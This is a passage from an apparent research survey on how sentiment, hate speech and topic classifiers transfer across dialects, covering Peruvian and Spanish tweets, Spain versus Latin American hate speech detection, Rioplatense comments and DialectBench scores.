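Such words may be rare in tweets, which have at most a few dozen words. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño sorted Spanish-language web pages by the country code in their addresses and compared samples from the different countries on 20 measures of style, such as word length, richness of vocabulary and readability. They found hardly any significant differences. They also point out that an individual text, especially a short one, may show no sign of its country. When they trained a classifier to recognise the country of a web page, letting it read up to 1,024 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy by about 2 points.

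### What happened with Peru

Unseen vocabulary can't explain the Peruvian score. Vocabulary overlap for Peru is only 2.1 points lower than for Spain and 0.5 points lower than for Uruguay, where the classifier scored 64.4.

Slang that carries a different tone is a more plausible explanation for the drop on Peruvian tweets, but Mexican tweets also contain plenty of it, and the classifier's performance barely fell on them. Peruvian Twitter vocabulary isn't unusually different either. When Tellez and colleagues compared the vocabularies of about 800 million tweets from 26 countries, Peru was among the countries closest to Mexico.

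It is also not the case that Peruvian tweets are simply hard to classify. In 2020, when teams could train on any data they liked, the two best systems reached a macro F1 of 63.6 and 63.4 on Peru. On Mexico they reached 63.4 and 63.3. (TASS calculates macro F1 differently from the Romanian studies, by averaging precision and recall over the labels first and combining them afterwards. The difference can be large. Luque's best score on the Spanish development tweets is 52.8 by this method and would be 45.9 by the usual one.)

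However, models trained only on Peruvian tweets scored low in 2019. Luque's 45.4% was his worst result for any country, although it won the Peruvian part of the competition. In the last column of his table, local training has an advantage of 9.4 points on the Peruvian development tweets but a disadvantage of 9.3 points on the Peruvian test tweets. Both sets are Peruvian, so the swing of nearly 19 points must come from some difference between them other than the variety of Spanish, which may also explain the low score.

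The likeliest thing is the mix of labels. Chiruzzo, Etcheverry and Rosá (2020), in *Análisis de Sentimiento para Tweets en Español*, call the neutral tweets the hardest to classify, and Luque's count for Spain shows by how much. His best classifier found 88% of the negative tweets and 73% of the positive ones. Of the 147 neutral tweets or tweets without sentiment, it placed only 22 (15%) under either of those two labels. If x is the share of such tweets in a test and the classifier gets 81.8% of all the others right, its accuracy with three labels is

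0.818 × (1 − x) + 0.150 × x.

If 25% of the tweets are neutral, as in Spain, this comes to 64.9%. If 48% are neutral, it comes to 49.7%, almost exactly the score that Srivastava and Chiang report for Peru. A classifier could therefore handle tweets from Peru as well as those from Spain and still score 15 points lower on them, if nearly half of the Peruvian tweets were neutral.

That calculation assumes BERT behaves like Luque's classifier. If BERT is better at neutral tweets, as it may be, their share would have to be higher still. The calculation shows only that the label mix could have been enough on its own. But a neutral-heavy mix in the Peruvian training and development tweets, with a more ordinary one in the official test, would also explain both parts of the swing in Luque's results. A classifier trained on the Peruvian tweets would have learned to answer "neutral" or "none" too often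 for the test, while one trained on tweets from elsewhere would have given those answers too rarely for the development set.

This raises doubt about which Peruvian tweets Srivastava and Chiang used. When trained on the other four countries, Luque's classifier did 16 points worse on Peru than on any other country in the development tweets, but only 2.5 points worse in the official test. Srivastava and Chiang's result looks like the one on the development tweets. Their voice-command test set was the same size as the validation set, so they may not have used the official test here either. Counting the labels in their 1,000 tweets would settle most of this.

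Two other explanations are possible. The Peruvian annotators may have applied the "neutral" label more broadly than the Spanish ones, which would have much the same effect as a different mix of tweets. Or the tweets may be about different events, such as an election or a football tournament, and express opinions that are hard to recognise without knowing those events. Neither would be a matter of dialect in the usual sense. The scores from the five runs vary little enough (±3.0) to rule out an unlucky random start.

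### Noise and the three conditions

Training on misspelled copies of the tweets made little difference to the average score over the five countries, which was 61.5 without noise and between 60.7 and 61.4 with it. Srivastava and Chiang used the same eight noise settings as for the voice commands. The largest gain in any country was 1.8 points, for Mexico, and the largest loss was 4.3 points, for Peru. Both came from the heaviest setting, and with this many combinations of country and setting, a few such differences will turn up by chance.

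Adding spelling noise to the training data could help little here, because spelling is the same in all five countries apart from the careless errors common in tweets, and the training tweets from Spain already contain plenty of those. Unseen tokens average six letters, long enough that many could be whole words. Training on misspellings such as "pina" and "piñja" doesn't teach a classifier that "piña" can mean bad luck.

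Srivastava and Chiang generalise from this that noise helps under three conditions: the task depends on surface cues, the overlap between training and test tokens is fairly high, and the tokens that don't overlap are short. The German and Italian commands meet all three conditions, while the tweets meet none. Moldovan news has an even higher overlap than the commands, but its few unseen tokens are long and identifying its topics takes more than a keyword.

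In the table, the home score is the accuracy on the training variety without noise, which Srivastava and Chiang treat as a sign of how far surface cues are enough. The last column shows the change at the best noise setting.

| Test | Home score | Lexical overlap | Average length of unseen tokens | Training examples | Best change from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss German and South Tyrolean commands | 98.2 | 84.7–89.1% | 4.4–4.8 | 10,000 | +20.4 and +32.2 |
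| Neapolitan commands | 97.5 | 90.2% | 5.2 | 10,000 | +13.5 |
| Moldovan news | 77.7 | 97.3% | 6.3 | about 11,750 | −0.8 |
| Latin American tweets | 66.9 | 60.7–63.0% | 5.8–6.0 | 1,126 | −0.2 to +1.8 |

The experiment can't separate these conditions, though each is plausible. Every test with an easy task also has short unseen tokens, and every test with a hard task has long ones, so noise might help because the task is easy or because the tokens are short. The overlap is even less informative, since noise fails at both the highest and lowest values. Srivastava and Chiang describe the commands as a happy balance between these extremes, but almost any explanation could be made to fit three tasks after the fact.

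Training set size varies along with the three conditions. The tweets come with a ninth as many training examples as the commands, which Srivastava and Chiang mention as a possible reason for the failure. The small training set also lowers the overlap, just as the large Romanian one raised it. Even the tweets from Spain share only 62.8% of their tokens with the training tweets, and that figure would be higher with 10,000 training tweets. Srivastava and Chiang take the low overlap as a sign that tweets have a varied vocabulary, which may be true, but part of it is due to the size of the sample.

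Even within one task, the length of unseen tokens doesn't by itself determine how much noise helps. Among the German-trained command classifiers, unseen tokens average 4.3 letters in both English and Italian, yet noise added 23 points in Italian and at most 1 in English. Neapolitan, which has longer unseen tokens than English, gained 13.5 points. A proper test would separate the effect of the task from that of spelling, for example by comparing voice commands in Peruvian Spanish, an easy task with few odd spellings, with sentiment in written Swiss German, a hard task with many. If noise helped only with the commands, the task would be the deciding factor, and if it helped only with the Swiss German, the spelling would be.

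### Encoders that have read more than Wikipedia

The TASS 2020 results give a first indication that an encoder pre-trained on the right kind of Spanish is a more promising remedy than noise. The two best systems were both BERT models. One was adapted to Spanish tweets, and the other, described by Palomino and Ochoa-Luna (2020) in *Palomino-Ochoa at TASS 2020*, was pre-trained on Wikipedia, TED talks and other general Spanish text. They finished within 1.5 points of each other in every country, with the tweet-adapted model slightly ahead in four of the five. Palomino and Ochoa-Luna also tried a multilingual encoder, pre-trained on about a hundred languages. It scored 52 to 56, against 63 to 66 for their Spanish one, a much larger gap than any difference between countries in their results.

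RoBERTuito took the idea further, with more than 500 million tweets of pre-training according to the 2024 study of party tweets. More tweets don't guarantee an even mix of countries, though. Tellez and colleagues collected 234 million from Argentina and 121 million from Spain, but 15 million from Peru and fewer than 400,000 from Cuba. Web text is also uneven. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño could identify the country of 13.5 million pages, of which 5.7 million are from Spain and 442,000 from Peru. Tamayo and colleagues warn that their new Spanish encoders may underrepresent Latin American Spanish for similar reasons.

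Recent work has therefore concentrated on sorting Spanish text by origin. *Elote, Choclo and Mazorca* produced a corpus of about 36 million web documents labelled by country. *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (2026) indexed 251 million Spanish documents for machine translation and trained a classifier to distinguish European from Latin American Spanish. The classifier's training text left out capitalised words so that it couldn't rely on place names and brands, much as the Romanian corpus masked names.

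In *IDIOLEX*, Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the encoder itself by training a Spanish encoder further on comments from regional Reddit communities. The training made the vectors of two sentences most similar if they came from the same comment, slightly less similar if they shared only an author, less again if they shared only a community, and least similar if they shared none of these. In part of the data, a language model marked grammatical features taken from a textbook on Spanish dialects, and the encoder also learned to predict these features in a later stage. The resulting vectors depend on how a sentence is phrased and very little on what it is about. The similarity between vectors has a correlation of only 0.09 with similarity in meaning.

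This encoder reached an F1 of 0.85 at identifying the national variety or varieties a sentence belongs to, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and 0.82 for the winner of a 2024 competition. It got the complete set of countries right for 62% of the sentences, which reflects how much Spanish the countries have in common. Kantharuban and colleagues tested it on identifying varieties and authors but not on sentiment, where it might even do worse than an ordinary encoder because it mostly ignores content.

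Generative models show a similar imbalance between countries. *It's the same but not the same* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them with multiple-choice questions on the grammar and vocabulary of seven varieties of Spanish. All nine did best on the Spanish of Spain, and only GPT-4o handled all seven varieties. These models are now well out of date.

The developers of Latam-GPT, released in June 2026, tried to correct the imbalance with more regional text. They continued pre-training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 230 billion words, which according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian school textbooks. An early independent test, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (2026), found that it answered 39.5% of questions about Latin American culture correctly,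 against 37.6% for Meta's own version. Its score fell from 61.5% to 45.8% on a Spanish test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and from 75.4 to 69.0 on a test of emotional reasoning, the closest of these tests to sentiment. The comparison can't show whether the regional text or the later instruction training caused the losses, because the developers haven't released the version from between those two stages.

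## Hate speech in European and Latin American Spanish

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, for instance because of their sex, religion or country of origin. Platforms use classifiers to find it, but a classifier trained on one variety of Spanish can make two kinds of error on another. It may miss an insult that is strong only in one region, leaving the people the insult targets unprotected, or flag a word that is harmless where the writer lives, which may lead the platform to delete an innocent post. The sentiment classifiers lost little performance when moved between Spanish-speaking countries, apart from Peru, but hate speech classifiers depend much more on insults, which differ a lot from place to place.

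*Analyzing Zero-Shot transfer Scenarios across Spanish variants for Hate Speech Detection* (Castillo-López, Riabi and Seddah, 2023) compares how two classifiers scored the same misogynistic tweet. The tweet contained "tonta" (a stupid woman), which is a much harsher insult in Spain than in Latin America. The classifier trained on tweets from Spain put the probability of misogyny at 99.9%, largely because of "tonta". The one trained on Latin American tweets put it at 1.8% and gave the word almost no weight.

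In Spain "fregar" means to scrub, so "anda a tu casa a fregar" (go home and scrub) is sexist when said to a woman. In Ecuador people would mostly understand the sentence as "go home and have some fun" or "go home and annoy someone else". A classifier trained on Spanish from Spain could easily flag the Ecuadorian sentence by mistake, though this is an illustration and not an observed error.

### Sorting tweets by where people posted them

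No public collection of Spanish hate speech against immigrants recorded the variety of each tweet, so Castillo-López and colleagues built one. They collected tweets posted within 520 km of Madrid or within 1,200 km of a point in southern Ecuador. The second circle leaves out Venezuela because they wanted to study what people in nearby countries write about Venezuelan migrants. Their search terms were mainly nationalities, country names and nicknames, with 72 for migration to Spain, 18 for migration from Venezuela and 26 general ones. Of the 75,834 tweets they collected, they labelled 2,500 from Spain and 1,500 from Latin America. They assigned each tweet's variety by location alone, so a Colombian tweeting from Madrid counts as a writer of European Spanish.

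Two annotators read every tweet. They were instructed to label it xenophobic only if it targeted immigrants as a group, or one person as a member of that group, and either spread or justified hatred or violence, or tried to dehumanise, hurt or intimidate. A third annotator settled the doubtful cases. The final count was 554 tweets labelled xenophobic, or 13.9%. The first two annotators agreed on 88% of the tweets, but labelling every tweet non-xenophobic would have matched 86% of the final labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.44 out of 1. No classifier is likely to score very high on labels this uncertain.

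The misogyny data comes from existing collections. All the tweets from Spain are from MisoCorpus-2020. The Latin American tweets are partly from the same collection, but 2,000 of the 3,596 come from a Mexican one that a single person labelled.

### The loss in each direction

They fine-tuned BETO, the Spanish BERT from the sentiment experiments, on one variety at a time. They reduced the larger training set to the size of the smaller, which left 1,392 training tweets per variety for misogyny and 840 for xenophobia. The table gives macro F1 averaged over five runs.

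| Subject | Trained on | Tested on Spain | Tested on Latin America | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | Spain | 89.6 | 70.5 | 19.1 |
| Misogyny | Latin America | 71.4 | 81.8 | 10.4 |
| Misogyny | *Shortfall* | 18.2 | 11.3 | |
| Xenophobia | Spain | 69.6 | 64.9 | 4.7 |
| Xenophobia | Latin America | 62.8 | 73.3 | 10.5 |
| Xenophobia | *Shortfall* | 6.8 | 8.4 | |

The loss averages 14.8 points for misogyny and 7.6 for xenophobia across the two directions. Castillo-López and colleagues report drops of 18 and 8 points, but those figures match two of the shortfalls. The drops they describe are 19.1 and 10.5 points.

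The xenophobia figures are uncertain because each test set has 450 tweets, of which only about 60 or 70 are xenophobic. Scores for the classifiers trained on Latin American tweets and tested on tweets from Spain also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

The error counts matter more for moderation than the scores do. On the tweets from Spain, the xenophobia classifier trained on Latin American data made 47 mistakes and the local one made 58. The Latin American classifier was therefore more accurate, but it missed 34 of the roughly 58 xenophobic tweets, while the local one missed 27. It made fewer mistakes overall because it flagged few tweets, which lowers its macro F1.

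With misogyny, the classifier trained on data from Spain made more errors of both kinds on Latin American tweets than the local classifier did. It wrongly flagged 117 harmless tweets, compared with 68 for the local one, and missed 93 misogynistic tweets, compared with 54. If the test set has the same share of misogynistic tweets as the collection it came from, about 62%, the classifier from Spain flagged around 41% of the harmless tweets and the local one around 24%. Both rates would be much lower on ordinary tweets. The Mexican collection, at least, was built by searching for words linked to sexism, so many of its harmless tweets look like misogyny at first sight.

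### Different words or different standards

A classifier trained on one variety of Spanish can fail on another because people use different words or because they judge the same words differently. Castillo-López and colleagues measured the difference in vocabulary by counting how many of the nouns and adjectives in each test set also occur in the training tweets. Between 45% and 50% do when both sets come from the same variety, and between 36% and 40% when they don't. This drop is about the same for misogyny (10 points) as for xenophobia (8 points), but the loss in F1 is twice as large for misogyny, so something besides vocabulary must contribute to it.

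Differences in labelling are a plausible explanation. The same three people labelled the xenophobia tweets from both regions, so the standard hardly changed between training and test. But more than half of the Latin American misogyny tweets, and none of the tweets from Spain, came from a different project with its own annotator. Part of the 14.8 points therefore probably reflects a change of dataset and annotator, which would lower a classifier's score even within one country.

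Using the same annotators also has a drawback, because all three were Latin American and may have misjudged expressions from Spain. The researchers tried to prevent this with notes on confusing expressions, and the third annotator had lived in Spain for some time. Still, the scores measure agreement with Latin American readers, and readers from Spain might have labelled some of the tweets differently.

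Readers in different countries can judge the same text differently. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts. Five people per country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. A classifier that reproduced the South African labels perfectly would therefore be wrong on about a quarter of the posts when judged by the Singaporean labels.

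Some of this disagreement is ordinary difference between individuals. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of five from all the annotators of a post, whatever their country. These groups agreed with each other clearly more often than groups from different countries did, so nationality matters as well. The posts were not typical, though, because the researchers found many of them by searching for words that people in one of the countries use against a local group. There is no comparable experiment here for Spanish, so it is unclear how much people in Madrid and Lima would disagree about the same tweet.

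### Argentine comments and prompted models

*Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (Pérez, Miguel and Cotik, 2025) compares a fine-tuned classifier with language models given only a written instruction, on the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay. The texts are replies to tweets by Argentine news outlets. The test set contains 5,670 replies, of which 479 are hateful. The hateful replies are directed at women, gay and transgender people, ethnic groups and immigrants, or the poor.

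The fine-tuned classifier was again BETO, further pre-trained on about five million Argentine comments and then trained on 36,420 labelled examples. The other three models were GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Aya, all now long out of date. Each prompt included a definition of hate speech, a note that the tweets were in Rioplatense Spanish, 12 worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

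Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags. Pérez and colleagues call their figures averages over the categories of hate, so the last two columns, which apply these averages to all 479 hateful comments, are rough estimates.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hateful comments found | Harmless comments flagged |
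|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, fine-tuned | 72.9 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 270 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 290 | 450 |
| Mixtral | 25.1 | 83.8 | 38.6 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Aya | 11.9 | 93.0 | 21.2 | 450 | 3,300 |

Aya finds nearly all the hate because it flags most of the comments. GPT-3.5 finds about 20 more hateful comments than BETO but wrongly flags about 350 more harmless ones. Pérez and colleagues suspect that safety training has made the prompted models oversensitive. They also point out that a majority vote hides disagreement between annotators, so some of the "harmless" labels may be debatable.

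GPT-3.5 did better than BETO on hate against gay and transgender people, which often contains no slur. One comment addressed a transgender footballer with "ponga huevos", literally "put eggs", which Argentine fans shout to mean "show some guts". Because "eggs" also means testicles, the comment mocked her body. BETO missed it, while GPT-3.5 and Mixtral both flagged it, although Mixtral wrongly explained that the comment accused her of lacking courage. Neither GPT-3.5 nor Mixtral flagged another comment that said she would bring the team goals and plenty of "eggs". BETO also missed a sexist remark that used "pingo", an Argentine word for a horse that is also slang for penis. GPT-3.5 explained the slang correctly.

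Buenos Aires slang also makes new words by swapping syllables. One of the 12 worked examples explained such a word, but both models failed on another, "gaver", a vulgar word for penis with its syllables reversed. They flagged a sexist comment about a Peruvian man under the wrong category, as an insult to Peruvians. A clearer false alarm was a sarcastic comment that "millionaire squatters" were not being evicted, posted under a news story about the eviction of indigenous Mapuche people. It targeted rich landowners, but both models labelled it racist towards the Mapuche. The comment used only ordinary words, but the models lacked the context of an Argentine land dispute.

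Regional words did not make the task harder overall. F1 was higher on comments containing a word from an online dictionary of Argentine expressions than on other comments: 60 versus 48 for BETO, 50 versus 37 for GPT-3.5 and 42 versus 32 for Mixtral. Many of these words are slurs, which make hate speech easy to detect for a classifier that has learned them. Hate speech is also more common in these comments (16%, versus 9% in the whole dataset), which by itself raises precision and therefore F1.

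BETO was trained on thousands of Argentine examples, so its result on regional words is weak evidence of how a classifier trained on tweets from Spain would perform. Pérez and colleagues did not train such a classifier, so neither a drop nor a shortfall can be calculated for Rioplatense Spanish.

### What helps a detector transfer

Castillo-López and colleagues compared only two regions. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. The scores correlated most strongly (0.46) with similarity between the training and test languages, calculated from a database of their structural features. They also correlated with overlap in the years when people wrote the texts (0.35), and had a weak negative correlation with the difference in the amount of training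 data (−0.19).

A correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, one point below the model trained on Persian, although the languages are unrelated. After reading examples, Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared religious and political themes may help in such cases, but they did not measure this. The 14 datasets also differ in their definitions of hate, their annotators and their topics, which may account for part of the pattern.

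Given their linguistic similarity, classifiers should transfer very well between two varieties of Spanish, and they do transfer better than between separate languages. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (Montariol, Riabi and Seddah, 2022) tested XLM-R on tweets about women and immigrants, with training sets of equal size in each language. On Spanish tweets, training on English instead of Spanish lowered scores by 26 points for tweets about women and 32 for tweets about immigrants. Between the two varieties of Spanish, the average loss was 15 points for tweets about women and 8 for tweets about immigrants.

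Bokaei and colleagues also read the posts that the models classified correctly and incorrectly. Models trained on one language recognised explicit hate, such as death wishes and open slurs, even in distant languages, but they mostly missed hate that relied on history or irony. The Spanish-trained model recognised openly abusive Chinese posts about feminists but missed one that belittled women by referring to a Tang dynasty emperor. This distinction is harder to make across varieties of Spanish, because readers in Seville take "tonta" as an open insult and readers in Quito take it as a mild one.

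Adding English, French and German training data raised the Spanish score from 90 to 96. Castillo-López and colleagues likewise recommend training on as many varieties of Spanish as possible, though they did not test a mixed training set on each variety separately.

A 2025 competition gives some evidence that classifiers can handle varieties of Spanish missing from their training data. At IberLEF (2025), a yearly set of contests on Spanish and other Iberian languages, teams classified Reddit posts as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people. The best team had a macro F1 of 53.0 on posts from Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, which the training data covered, and 50.9 on posts from Latin American countries it did not cover. The team first translated every post into English, partly to even out dialect differences. The small gap is encouraging, but both scores are low, and the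 two tests contained different posts.

### Whose insults the datasets contain

The available training data covers the Spanish-speaking world very unevenly. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced 13,273 tweets from four Spanish hate speech datasets to their authors' countries. Most came from Chile or Spain. Far fewer tweets came from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru than would be expected from their numbers of speakers or of Facebook and Instagram users.

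Chile's large share comes mainly from 9,834 tweets that Arango Monnar, Perez and colleagues labelled for *Resources for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*. They labelled Chilean tweets because the existing Spanish collections lacked local words and targets of hate. Peru and Venezuela would need similar work.

Until then, Tonneau and colleagues argue, people in the missing countries are likely to suffer both errors. A classifier trained on few examples of Peruvian slurs will leave them up, and one that has learned what is offensive in Spain will take down harmless Peruvian posts. Lowering the score at which a platform removes a post would catch more slurs but also delete more harmless posts. Tonneau and colleagues inferred this from the data without running any classifiers, but the misogyny results are consistent with it.

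A survey of hate speech datasets recommends choosing annotators from the same place as the texts. Two thirds of the Spanish datasets it covers give the origins of both the texts and the annotators, and these match at least partly. None of the English datasets gives both. In one widely used collection of English tweets, 48% of the annotators were in Venezuela.

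## Topic and sentiment tests across dozens of varieties

The Spanish hate speech results mix the effects of dialect with differences in who collected and labelled the tweets, and the same problem makes it hard to compare studies. Faisal and colleagues built DialectBench to put many varieties through the same tests. They searched ten years of computational linguistics papers for usable dialect data and assembled tests for 281 varieties and ten tasks, including parsing, translation and question answering. Two of the tasks resemble the news and tweet experiments. Topic classification covers 38 varieties in 15 groups, and sentiment analysis covers nine varieties, all Arabic.

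### Groups, standards and ways of training

Faisal and colleagues grouped the varieties using Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages and their family trees. In each group, one variety with plenty of data, often the one with the most speakers, serves as the standard. Some groups are surprising, such as the "High German" group for topics, which contains Luxembourgish (the standard) and Limburgish but no German.

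Dialect data is too uneven to train every classifier the same way. Faisal and colleagues fine-tuned on a variety's own training data where it existed, mainly for parsing and part-of-speech tagging, and otherwise on the standard variety in its group or a mixture of varieties. English training data exists for almost every task, so they also trained on English alone and tested on everything else. They call this zero-shot, although the classifier has to transfer between languages, not just from a standard variety to its dialect.

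The tests used mBERT and XLM-R, mostly with default settings, because the aim was to cover many varieties rather than to find the best score for each. Some low scores therefore come from failed training. On one Norwegian parsing test, XLM-R scored 56.1 after training on English but 8.3 after training on Norwegian, while mBERT scored 78.4 with the same Norwegian training.

### Topics in 38 varieties

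The topic sentences come from SIB-200, which builds on FLORES-200, a collection of parallel translations. Its makers labelled the English sentences by topic and copied each label to the translations, so content and labels stay the same across varieties, as in the voice commands. The sets are small. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) reports 701 training sentences in the standard variety and 204 test sentences per dialect. At 80% accuracy, a score from 204 sentences has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

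To compare varieties, Faisal and colleagues use the relative gap,

G = (S(u) − S(v)) / S(u),

where S(u) is a classifier's score on the baseline variety u, usually the group's standard, and S(v) is the same classifier's score on another variety v. After training on English, for example, mBERT scores 87.67 on Italian and 75.22 on Sicilian, a gap of 12.45 / 87.67, or 14.2%. They average the gaps within each group and then over the groups. Only 11 of the 15 topic groups have a second variety to compare.

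When mBERT is trained on English, the average gap between a standard and its relatives is 12.5%. When it is trained on the group's standard, the gap is −1.9%, so the other varieties appear slightly easier than the standard. The table gives the F1 scores behind some of these gaps. The 2024 paper mixed up the column headings for these scores, and *Testing the Boundaries of LLMs* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos, 2025) prints the same scores with the correct headings.

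| Standard and other variety | English-trained: standard | English-trained: other | Gap | Group-trained: standard | Group-trained: other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic, Moroccan | 85.3 | 73.9 | 13.3% | 86.7 | 78.8 | 9.2% |
| Italian, Sicilian | 87.7 | 75.2 | 14.2% | 86.7 | 72.7 | 16.1% |
| Latvian, Latgalian | 76.4 | 55.7 | 27.1% | 80.6 | 63.7 | 21.0% |
| North and South Azerbaijani | 80.5 | 65.9 | 18.1% | 82.0 | 69.7 | 15.0% |
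| Norwegian Bokmål, Nynorsk | 83.8 | 85.7 | −2.2% | 83.8 | 89.2 | −6.4% |
| Chinese (simplified), Cantonese | 88.7 | 89.5 | −0.8% | 88.9 | 88.7 | 0.2% |
| Northern and Southern Sotho | 35.6 | 32.6 | 8.6% | 34.9 | 39.9 | −14.5% |
| Northern and Central Kurdish | 33.2 | 13.1 | 60.6% | 10.5 | 16.9 | −61.3% |

Latgalian (spoken in eastern Latvia), Sicilian and Moroccan Arabic lose between 8 and 21 points. South Azerbaijani loses 12 to 15, probably in part because its test sentences are in Arabic script and the North Azerbaijani ones are in Latin script. Nynorsk and Cantonese lose almost nothing. Both forms of Norwegian have official spellings and were included separately in mBERT's pre-training, so Nynorsk is more a second standard than a dialect.

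Training on a related language instead of English made surprisingly little difference. Across the 38 varieties, mBERT's average rose from 74.5 to 75.3 and XLM-R's fell from 73.1 to 70.4. Latgalian gained 8 points from Latvian training examples, but Sicilian lost 2.5 with Italian ones. An encoder that can represent a variety apparently needs only a few hundred examples in any well-known language to learn to classify topics. When it can't represent the variety, examples in the related standard language help only a little.

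### Dividing by a score near zero

The −1.9% is an artefact of the formula. The relative gap is 1 − S(v)/S(u), where S(u) is the score on the standard and S(v) is the score on the other variety. It cannot exceed 100%, which it reaches when S(v) is zero, but it has no lower limit because S(v)/S(u) grows without bound as S(u) approaches zero.

Kurdish comes close to this case. mBERT's pre-training text contained neither Northern nor Central Kurdish, and 701 sentences are far too few to teach it a language. After training within the group, it scored 10.45 on Northern Kurdish and 16.86 on Central Kurdish. With six or seven topics (the two DialectBench papers disagree on the number), random guessing would be right about 15% of the time, so the classifier was useless on both. With Northern Kurdish as the standard, the 6.4-point difference is divided by 10.45, which gives −61.3%. If Faisal and colleagues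 had chosen Central Kurdish instead, the same scores would give +38%.

The choice of standard matters even more where the classifier was trained on a different variety. Northern Kurdish is the baseline, but the training sentences were in Central Kurdish, which is written in Arabic script, while the northern test sentences are in Latin script. As expected, the classifier did better on Central Kurdish, so the formula gave a negative gap. Similarly, the classifier for Luxembourgish and Limburgish was trained on Dutch, and the one for Venetian and Lombard was trained on Italian.

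Leaving out Kurdish changes the average loss from −1.9% to 4.0% for group-trained classifiers and from 12.5% to 7.7% for English-trained ones. Leaving out Sotho as well, which mBERT also lacked in pre-training, gives 6.1% and 7.6%. So where the classifiers work at all, a variety loses 6% to 8% on average compared with its standard, whether the classifier was trained on English or on the variety's own group.

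In name recognition, the task of finding people, places and organisations in a sentence, the average gap for the Sorbian languages of eastern Germany is −1162.7%. The classifier was trained on Upper Sorbian and scored 38.2 on it, but only 3.0 on Lower Sorbian, which serves as the baseline, so the 35-point difference is about twelve times the baseline score. After training on English, the same encoder scored 71.0 on Lower and 65.4 on Upper Sorbian, a gap of only 8%. Sorbian lowers the average for name recognition to −28.6%. The task has at most 27 groups, so without Sorbian the average would be at least +15%.

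Faisal and colleagues conclude, from the absolute values of these averages, that disparities generally grow when models are trained on a group's own data instead of English. The parsing and name recognition results support this, but the topic figures don't. They attribute the larger deviations to the uneven quality of the training data, which fits Kurdish and Sorbian well. When a classifier has failed on its baseline, the gap can't show how well it handles dialects, so it would be safer to report such groups separately or to give the drop in points next to the percentage.

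### Swiss German, Spanish and Moldovan

Neither the topic test nor the sentiment test includes Swiss German, Moldovan or the national varieties of Spanish. The topic data has no Romanian and only one variety of Spanish, which serves as the standard for Portuguese, Galician and Occitan. These two tests therefore cannot be used to check the results on Swiss commands, Latin American tweets or Chișinău news.

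All three do appear in other DialectBench tasks. mBERT trained on English scores 28% lower on Swiss German than on German in tagging parts of speech (62.6 against 87.1) and 49% lower in parsing (36.8 against 72.7). In recognising names, it scores only 5% lower on Alemannic, the dialect group that includes Swiss German, than on German (75.4 against 79.1). The test texts differ between tasks and the dialect sets are small, but it is plausible that names have the smallest gap and parsing the largest, because a name usually looks the same in German and in dialect, while a parser has to work out the role of every word in the sentence. Similarly, when voice assistants were tested on colloquial German, changes in grammar hurt the slots much more than the intents.

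In an additional analysis, Faisal and colleagues weight the average parsing score by number of speakers. The plain average of the best German score (76.5) and the best Swiss German one (36.8) is 56.6. The weighted average is 76.5, the same as for German alone. Even a few million speakers should have lowered it slightly, so Swiss German seems to have had no weight. Faisal and colleagues warn against relying on the weighted average alone.

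For Moldovan, the only test is name recognition. mBERT trained on Romanian scored 94.2 on Romanian and 60.6 on Moldovan, which is 36% lower and a much larger drop than any in the news experiments. However, the sentences come from Wikipedia, whose old Moldovan edition used Cyrillic, so the Moldovan test text was probably in a different alphabet from the Romanian training text. Spanish is divided into national varieties only in dialect identification, where mBERT identified Argentine sentences with an F1 score of 84.8 and sentences from Spain with 86.3.

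### Three Arabic dialects that are nearly Standard Arabic

Arabic has nine varieties in the topic data, more than any other group, but some of them may barely differ from Modern Standard Arabic. Srivastava and Chiang report that Laurie Burchell, a researcher at Common Crawl, found substantial overlap between Modern Standard Arabic and three of the dialect versions in FLORES: Mesopotamian (Iraq), Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen) and Najdi (central Saudi Arabia). SIB-200 takes its sentences from FLORES, so it has the same overlap.

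The scores fit this. After training on English, mBERT scored 85.3 on Standard Arabic and between 83.0 and 85.0 on the three suspect versions, but no more than 81.8 on any of the other five dialects. Without those three versions, its average gap for Arabic rises from 4.6% to 6.7%.

Srivastava and Chiang checked the effect of the near-duplicates on a different kind of classifier. They averaged the vectors that an unchanged generative model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, produces for the words of a sentence, and trained a logistic regression on those averages using only Standard Arabic sentences. This topic classifier was right on 77.5% of the Standard Arabic test sentences. On the dialects it averaged 73.9% with the near-duplicates and 72.2% without them, so removing them increases the drop from 3.6 to 5.3 points, which is still small. The classifier handles translated dialect sentences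 quite well, with Moroccan the hardest at 67.6%.

### Nine sentiment scores from eight collections

The Arabic sentiment scores vary much more than the topic scores. The better of the two encoders correctly classifies 94.6% of the Tunisian texts but 58.9% of the South Levantine ones, which come from Lebanon. The table shows XLM-R's accuracy and F1 and, for comparison, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023).

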